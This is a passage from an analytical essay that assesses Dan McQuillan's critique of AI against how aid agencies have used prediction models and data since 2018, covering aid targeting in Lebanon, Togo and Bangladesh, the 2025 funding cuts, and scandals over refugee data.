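McQuillan could reply that a tool that reduces the work of rationing also makes cuts easier. His later article *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover* gives an example. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body of the second Trump administration, set out to review all 76,000 contracts of the Department of Veterans Affairs within 30 days. Its staff had a language model ready by the second day. They instructed it to spare contracts that directly supported patient care and to list those concerned with diversity for cancellation. The political aims came from the people who wrote the instructions,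 but staff could hardly have read so many contracts in a month without the model. The case shows AI extending what a government can do, though it concerns contracts, and McQuillan does not connect it to any deaths.

### Border necrotechnics

The lawyer and anthropologist Petra Molnar connects technology to migrants' deaths more directly. She uses the term "border necrotechnics" for the automated systems, databases and surveillance through which states and companies decide which lives are "killable, deportable, or indefinitely surveilled". In *The Racial Necrotechnics That Lead to Death By Design at Automated Borders* (2026), she explains that cameras, drones and sensors push people onto more dangerous routes, where heat or water kills them and their deaths look like accidents. She cites research by the geographers Samuel Chambers, Geoffrey Boyce and Sarah Lanius, who found that deaths in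 the Arizona desert rose sharply after the United States introduced surveillance towers, as crossings shifted to more remote areas.

This fits Mbembe's concept much better than a refused prescription does. Molnar says the system is working as designed, and American policy offers some support for that. In its 1994 strategy, the US Border Patrol already expected that closing the usual routes would force people over more hostile terrain. But that was long before anyone automated the border, and a camera on a tower need not involve machine learning. Her most recent case is also harder to attribute to technology. In late July 2026, tens of thousands of people swam around the breakwaters at Ceuta, a Spanish city on the Moroccan coast, and at least 88 of them died in waters full of patrol boats and sensors. They were in the water as much because of fences and visa rules as because of the sensors.

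Molnar does not mention McQuillan in the article. She takes the idea most directly from Mbembe, and through him from Frantz Fanon, who wrote about colonial violence. She also credits the legal scholar Tendayi Achiume and two scholars of race and technology, Simone Browne and Ruha Benjamin. McQuillan had cited Browne, Benjamin and Fanon in 2020 and 2021, so the reading he and Molnar share may explain the resemblance.

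### Reviews, and the turn to decomputing

Nathan Schneider reviewed *Resisting AI* and praised it as clear and generous to its readers. He agreed that the real enemy is the power behind the technology, but found McQuillan vague about what a better technology would be or do. He suspected that many readers would not recognise their own experience with chatbots in an account of "dehumanizing necropolitics". He also called the recent record of popular assemblies "tragically meager", noting that a conventional trade union, the Writers Guild of America, had won the nearest thing to a major victory against corporate AI.

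The point about chatbots does little harm to McQuillan's case, since a person who enjoys using a chatbot can still lose a benefit because of a score. The point about assemblies is serious, because the book's remedy depends on them. McQuillan partly answers it in his later article, though without naming Schneider. He still wants people's councils, but he now suggests forming them from union branches, parent-teacher associations and activist groups, which already have members and somewhere to meet. Çetin (2026), reviewing the Turkish edition in *Yapay Zekaya Direnmek*, is closer to McQuillan on the technology and treats simplification as inherent in how AI classifies.

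McQuillan has become less hopeful about AI. In the manifesto he wrote that the impact of machine learning "can be changed", and in 2019 he still wanted an AI that "helps raise up whole populations". By 2020 he was calling for an "alter-AI" while also saying that people had to destroy AI's optimisation, not reform it. In the book he denied that AI is simply a tool for good or bad ends. He still left open the possibility of an acceptable AI if it would "replace optimization with commonization", meaning roughly that it would serve what people hold in common.

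Since then he has argued for "decomputing". HOLO's *Dan McQuillan Considers the (Terrible) Ecology of AI* (2024) quotes him using the word that June for "a logic for resisting datacentres". In the article on the techno-fascist takeover he defines it as a combination of degrowth (the idea that economies should stop pursuing endless growth) and a critical politics of technology. His politics of technology draws on the social critic Ivan Illich, who wanted "convivial" tools that leave people free. Councils would ask how any new technology affects relations between people and how it interacts with living things, and would oppose technologies that failed this test. In *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum* (2026), McQuillan adds "deautomatisation". He also rejects "digital sovereignty", the effort to put digital technology under national or European control, because he thinks it helps an emerging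 "technofascism".

Much of this programme targets a different technology from the one in the manifesto. A model that ranks 1,000 households by their roofs and motorcycles runs on an ordinary laptop, so people could block every new data centre without affecting it. Under deautomatisation, officials would go back to judging cases themselves instead of relying on the model. The family with the metal roof could then explain about the flood, but the outcome would depend on whether the official believed them.

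## How aid agencies have used AI since 2018, and how the forecast has fared

In 2018, McQuillan forecast humanitarian scandals driven by AI. Eight years later, many aid workers use AI, but mainly for paperwork. A few large programmes rank people with statistical models, and one was already running when he wrote. The best-known scandals have come from data that agencies collected and shared, and did not involve prediction.

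### Office work with chatbots

The fullest figures on everyday use come from two surveys by the Humanitarian Leadership Academy, which trains aid workers, and Data Friendly Space, a non-profit that builds AI tools for them. *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence in 2025?* (2025) drew 2,539 responses from 144 countries and territories. It found that 93% of respondents had tried AI at work and 70% used it at least weekly. The January 2026 follow-up, *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026), had 1,729 respondents, 95% of whom had used AI.

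Respondents mostly used AI to write, edit, translate and summarise. About 68% of those using AI relied on commercial tools such as ChatGPT and Copilot. Fewer than 10% of respondents used AI for coding, machine learning, forecasting or satellite images, the group of uses that includes the triage McQuillan had in mind. One charity worker in Yemen came a little closer to triage by using a chatbot to design a spreadsheet that removes duplicate names from a list of aid recipients. The worker did not give the chatbot the list, but a mistake in the spreadsheet could still leave a family without aid.

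Respondents chose to take part, and the organisers recruited them largely through their own networks and an online learning platform. The organisers acknowledge that this probably favoured people who like technology, so 95% is likely too high for aid workers in general. The surveys are also a poor guide to how much agencies use AI for targeting, because a handful of analysts can run a model that ranks a million people.

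Staff have taken up AI faster than managers have written policies for it. Only 23% of respondents in 2026 said their organisation had a formal AI policy. The figure was 39% in UN agencies and 13% in local organisations, according to the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *75% of humanitarians now use AI regularly* (2026).

Agencies also have official AI projects. The International Rescue Committee counts 20 in *How the IRC is using AI to reach more people in crisis*. In Somalia, the World Food Programme uses AI to decide where to place supplies before hunger worsens, according to *In Somalia, AI Is Helping Deliver Food to Hungry Families* (allAfrica, 2026). *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (Geo News, 2026) describes remote-controlled trucks for dangerous roads and the use of phone data to detect mass displacement. These projects help agencies choose places and routes but don't determine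 which families get the food.

### The cash formula in Lebanon

In Lebanon, UNHCR and WFP had been using a formula to choose which families received aid since 2016. In *Targeting humanitarian aid using administrative data* (2020), Altındağ, O'Connell and colleagues describe a version they built from 2018 data to allocate more than $380 million a year in aid to Syrian refugees. Three of the team worked for UNHCR.

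Interviewers measured the spending of 4,364 refugee households. The researchers linked these households to UNHCR's registration records and fitted a "lasso", a kind of linear regression that leaves out facts that add little to the prediction. They could then predict spending for every registered household from facts such as its size, its members' ages and schooling, any disabilities and the district where it lived. A household counted as severely vulnerable if it spent less than $87 per person a month.

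The model missed 26.7% of the households below the line (its exclusion error), and 30.9% of the households it selected were above the line. The team then tested it on 521 households that were not used to build it, and both error rates were 29 to 30%.

The formula does better than a lottery with as many places, which would have missed nearly half of the poor households. Visiting every family to record its possessions would have cut the exclusion error only to 24.3%, at a cost of about $5 million. The researchers calculated that this money could support 2,300 more families, roughly the number of extra families the less accurate method would miss. But the formula still falls far short of reaching every poor family. On the researchers' figure of 110,000 eligible families, it would leave out about 29,000.

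McQuillan's objection about face-to-face contact also applies here. The researchers acknowledge that selection by their method involves no contact between field staff and refugees, and that they arranged the extra visits partly to win over sceptical staff. UNHCR's records had nothing on housing, although a single question about it would have made the model about as accurate as the full survey. A family in Lebanon could therefore lose its place because the model had no data showing that it lived in a tent, unlike the invented family, which lost its place because the model counted its roof.

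*Geographic poverty targeting in social protection programs* (Altındağ, O'Connell and Achour, 2024) reports that only a few UN staff could see the scores. This made cheating difficult, but presumably also made it hard for a family to show that its score was wrong.

The same paper reports an experiment that supports McQuillan's point about who sets the criterion. In 2021 and 2022 the agencies divided one budget among Lebanon's 26 districts under each of four definitions of poverty, all of which they had designed themselves, and assigned households to the definitions at random. For 35% of households, the amount of aid depended on the definition. The district of Zahle received 15.6% of the money when poverty meant low spending but 4.9% when it meant severe food insecurity, because families there have little money but live in farming country with low rents. A more accurate model could not have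 determined which share was right.

### Phone records in Togo and Bangladesh

Togo's government had no register of poor households when Covid-19 arrived in 2020. It first paid informal workers in and around the capital, using the electoral roll to find them. To reach the rural poor, it worked with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash, and with researchers who estimated poverty from phone use. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, trained a model on surveys of phone subscribers and records from both mobile operators. The programme had money for 29% of people in the 100 poorest cantons, Togo's smallest administrative areas.

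The model missed 53% of the people it was meant to find, while the other methods available to the government would have missed between 59% and 78%. The researchers also simulated a national programme, in which a formula using a household survey did much better than phone data. But Togo had no such survey of the whole population and no time to carry one out.

A later study, *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025), allows a comparison with selection by neighbours. The researchers worked with GiveDirectly in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, on a programme for the poorest 21% of households. The table gives the exclusion errors from both studies.

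| Method | Togo, rural programme | Togo, simulated national programme | Bangladesh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone records and machine learning | 53% | 50% | 68% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% | 79% |
| Poorest areas first | 61% | 55% | 76% |
| Poorest occupations first | 59% | 48% | not tested |
| Selection by neighbours | not tested | not tested | 74% |
| Formula using a household survey | not tested | 37% | 48% |

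The figures for the rural programme are weaker evidence than the others. The researchers could not measure people's spending by phone during the pandemic, so they judged every method against an estimate of poverty calculated with a formula.

The model was only one of several barriers to aid in Togo. Applicants needed a voter card and a phone, and in rural areas 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men. More than a quarter of those who tried to register never succeeded. The model did not wrongly reject women more often than men, but the researchers could test this only on households with phone records. When the data or the model was 18 months old, precision (the share of selected people who were really poor) fell by 10 to 14%, which cancelled most of the gain over selecting people by area. This bears out McQuillan's warning about changing conditions.

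In the Bangladesh study, groups of 12 to 25 residents chose the poorest fifth of their neighbourhood and did only slightly better than a lottery, which looks bad for McQuillan's people's councils. But the researchers judged their choices by household spending, while the residents had been asked about "socioeconomic status". The residents were also more likely than the phone model to pick widows and widowers, so they may have had a different idea of need. They also couldn't change the programme's rules, as a people's council could.

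GiveDirectly describes the pilot more favourably than the study does. In its summary, GiveDirectly says that phone targeting "matched survey-based methods", although the survey formula found far more of the poorest households. Further down the page, it concedes that the survey was more accurate. The main advantage of phone targeting is its lower cost. Aiken and colleagues estimate that it would do the most good in up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes, chiefly those that must screen many households on a small budget.

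### The cuts of 2025

Budgets then shrank much further. International humanitarian aid fell by 11% in 2024, the largest drop on record, according to the Humanitarian Leadership Academy, which cited projections that government funding could fall by another 34 to 45% by the end of 2025. In January 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid and later closed the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had helped pay for the Bangladesh pilot. The United States had supplied about 40% of UNHCR's money, according to L'Orient Today's *Unprecedented budget cuts in Lebanon*.

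By June, UNHCR had suspended aid for nearly 350,000 of the most vulnerable refugees in Lebanon, its spokesperson said in Syriac Press' *UNHCR Lebanon halts primary health support for Syrian refugees amid funding shortfall* (2025). In September, it had 26% of the money it needed there (UNHCR, 2025). The 29,000 families that the formula would have missed come to about 150,000 people, at five to a family. The suspension affected more than twice as many people, and no improvement to the model could have prevented it.

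In Kenya, the cuts led to a triage much like the one in the manifesto. Until August 2025, everyone in the Kakuma refugee camp received the same food aid. According to the Refugee Studies Centre at Oxford, WFP then sorted refugees into four categories by vulnerability, and tens of thousands lost their food aid. Across Kakuma, the nearby settlement of Kalobeyei and the Dadaab camps, WFP fed only the two most vulnerable categories, 69% of the refugee population, which left out roughly 230,000 people (WFP 2025). The Refugee Law Initiative's *Rethinking refugee differentiated assistance model* (2025) argues that the sorting wrongly counted some better-off households as extremely vulnerable, while desperate ones got nothing.

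It is unclear whether a learned model was involved in this. In an earlier update, WFP said that it and UNHCR had used data from a national social registry to refine the categories, and that refugees would have a means of recourse. The refinement could have involved a statistical score or a simple set of rules. Kakuma shows how much harm a ranking can do when the budget collapses, but it is weak evidence that AI caused the harm.

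Lebanon is better evidence that a model wrongly excludes people, because the model's makers published its error rate. It caused less of a scandal than the cases below, and the manifesto helps to explain why. An error rate does not identify the families who were wrongly excluded, and a family that cannot see its score has little to show a journalist. Counting scandals may therefore understate the harm. But a survey would have missed almost as many families, so most of the harm comes from having to guess who is poor, whatever the method.

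### Palantir, the Rohingya and stolen data

In February 2019 WFP announced a five-year, $45 million partnership with Palantir, an American data-analysis company that also worked for intelligence and immigration agencies. WFP wanted help managing its supplies and data, and said that Palantir would not receive personal information about the people it fed. Critics feared that Palantir could still learn a good deal about those people from the other data, and that working with the company would damage trust in WFP. Their objections were to the partner and its access to data, and no one had shown that anybody had been denied food because of a Palantir model.

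The registration of Rohingya refugees did more direct damage. After the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, fled from Myanmar to Bangladesh in 2017, UNHCR helped to register them with biometric scans and classified them as "Myanmar nationals". Fast (2026) recounts in *Unfinished Critique and the Duality of Humanitarian Digital Technologies* that refugees protested because the label erased their identity and because they feared that their data would reach the government they had fled. The data did reach that government, but accounts differ on how. Fast writes that UNHCR shared it with Myanmar, while Human Rights Watch, which exposed the case in June 2021, reported that UNHCR gave it to Bangladesh, whose government passed it to Myanmar so that Myanmar could assess people for return. UNHCR maintained that the refugees had consented.

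*Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked* (Fatafta, Coppi and Khan, June 2026) condemned a cyberattack on WFP that exposed data about Palestinians in Gaza. Like the Rohingya case, this exposure required only a database and no AI. On this record, McQuillan was right to expect scandals over technology but has so far been wrong about which technology would cause them.

Collection and prediction are partly linked, however. The formula used in Lebanon works because UNHCR already holds detailed records on the Syrian refugees registered there, and an agency that wants better predictions has a reason to collect more. Refugees allowed to debate only the formula would have no say over the database it uses.

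### Who can overrule the system

Two articles from July 2026 bear on McQuillan's dismissal of the "humanitarian-in-the-loop". The first, Mahanta and Johnson's *Beyond the algorithm*, describes a Data Friendly Space system that collects documents on a crisis and summarises them with a language model. After the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, the system took in government propaganda as news. A local information unit noticed this, and staff removed the propaganda from the analysis. In the Occupied Palestinian Territories, the system reported on Gaza and the West Bank together, which hid how much worse conditions were in Gaza. Staff reconfigured it to report on each governorate separately.

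Review did some good here, but Data Friendly Space was describing its own product and could report only the errors that somebody had caught. Its analysts also knew the region and could compare one document with another. An officer checking a household's predicted spending has no second document and would have to visit the household. Mahanta and Johnson themselves warn that reviewers who do not understand a system can become "passive validators".

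Vinck and Pham, who founded KoboToolbox, a data-collection platform that tens of thousands of organisations use, are closer to McQuillan. In *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model*, they argue that a human in the loop is not enough unless that person can really challenge the system and the institution takes responsibility for the result. They call AI "the technology of humanitarian austerity" and ask who can say no to it. They also warn against using language models to simulate what refugees would say. McQuillan had expected agencies to turn consultation into training data, but a simulation would let them skip consultation altogether.

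Vinck and Pham want rules that ban some uses of AI, guarantee human review and give people a right to refuse other uses. They are adding AI to their own platform, and they do not explain how a refugee could exercise the right to refuse against the agency that provides their food. Two cases in Fast's essay suggest that people's ability to refuse depends on their bargaining power. Rohingya refugees, who had fled their own state, protested against their registration, but their data reached Myanmar anyway. Ukrainians had the support of a functioning state, and their government and civil society groups refused to allow biometric registration at all.

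### Technocolonialism and its critics

Mirca Madianou, who organised the 2018 symposium, uses both cases in her book *Technocolonialism* (2025). She argues that technology combines with business interests and state power to rework colonial relations. The book supplies much of the detail about these relations that the manifesto lacked.

Some of her evidence is historical. Colonial officials took fingerprints because they suspected local people of claiming pensions twice, and UNHCR introduced iris scans to catch refugees who registered twice. The parallel shows that the suspicion is old, but the scans may still be justified, since double claims use up food that others need.

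Her evidence on feedback is more damaging. She found that digital complaint channels served mainly to satisfy donors and silenced people whose grievance was being left out of the aid. After Typhoon Haiyan in the Philippines, people missing from the aid lists had more success repeatedly texting community leaders than using these channels. Her findings give some support to McQuillan's suspicion of participation, for which he offered no evidence.

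In February 2026, Larissa Fast, who also spoke at the symposium, reviewed the book alongside Fleur Johns's *#Help* and Kristin Bergtora Sandvik's *Humanitarian Extractivism*. She finds their analyses convincing but objects that they tend to choose cases where technology did harm, such as the Palantir deal, which appears in all three books. Her counterexample is the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016. Health workers without phone credit or internet access could not report cases, so officials assumed there were none, and the response slowed. Elsewhere in the epidemic, a text-messaging system helped organisations find and answer false rumours. The example, from a report Fast co-wrote for USAID, concerns communication rather than prediction, but it shows that a lack of data can also kill people.

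Fast does not discuss McQuillan's manifesto, but the objection also applies to it, because McQuillan did not compare machine learning with other ways of choosing who gets aid. Making that comparison changes the conclusion in Lebanon and Togo.

Fast also complains that the books offer few practical steps. Only Madianou proposes reforms, such as designing technology from the bottom up and organising in solidarity with aid recipients, and Fast finds these too large to act on. With USAID gone, agencies are already deciding which data systems to keep.

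In her book, Madianou describes aid as a "humanitarian machine" that can absorb criticism without fundamental change. Agencies invite critics like her to their events, adopt some of their proposals and carry on much as before. On this view, a list of practical steps might only help the machine run more smoothly. Fast partly agrees, and admits that many concrete solutions address problems only superficially.

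Madianou's argument is hard to test because it fits an agency that reforms just as well as one that refuses to. It would be easier to test if Madianou said which change would count as fundamental, perhaps a rule that refugees may refuse a biometric scan and still receive food.
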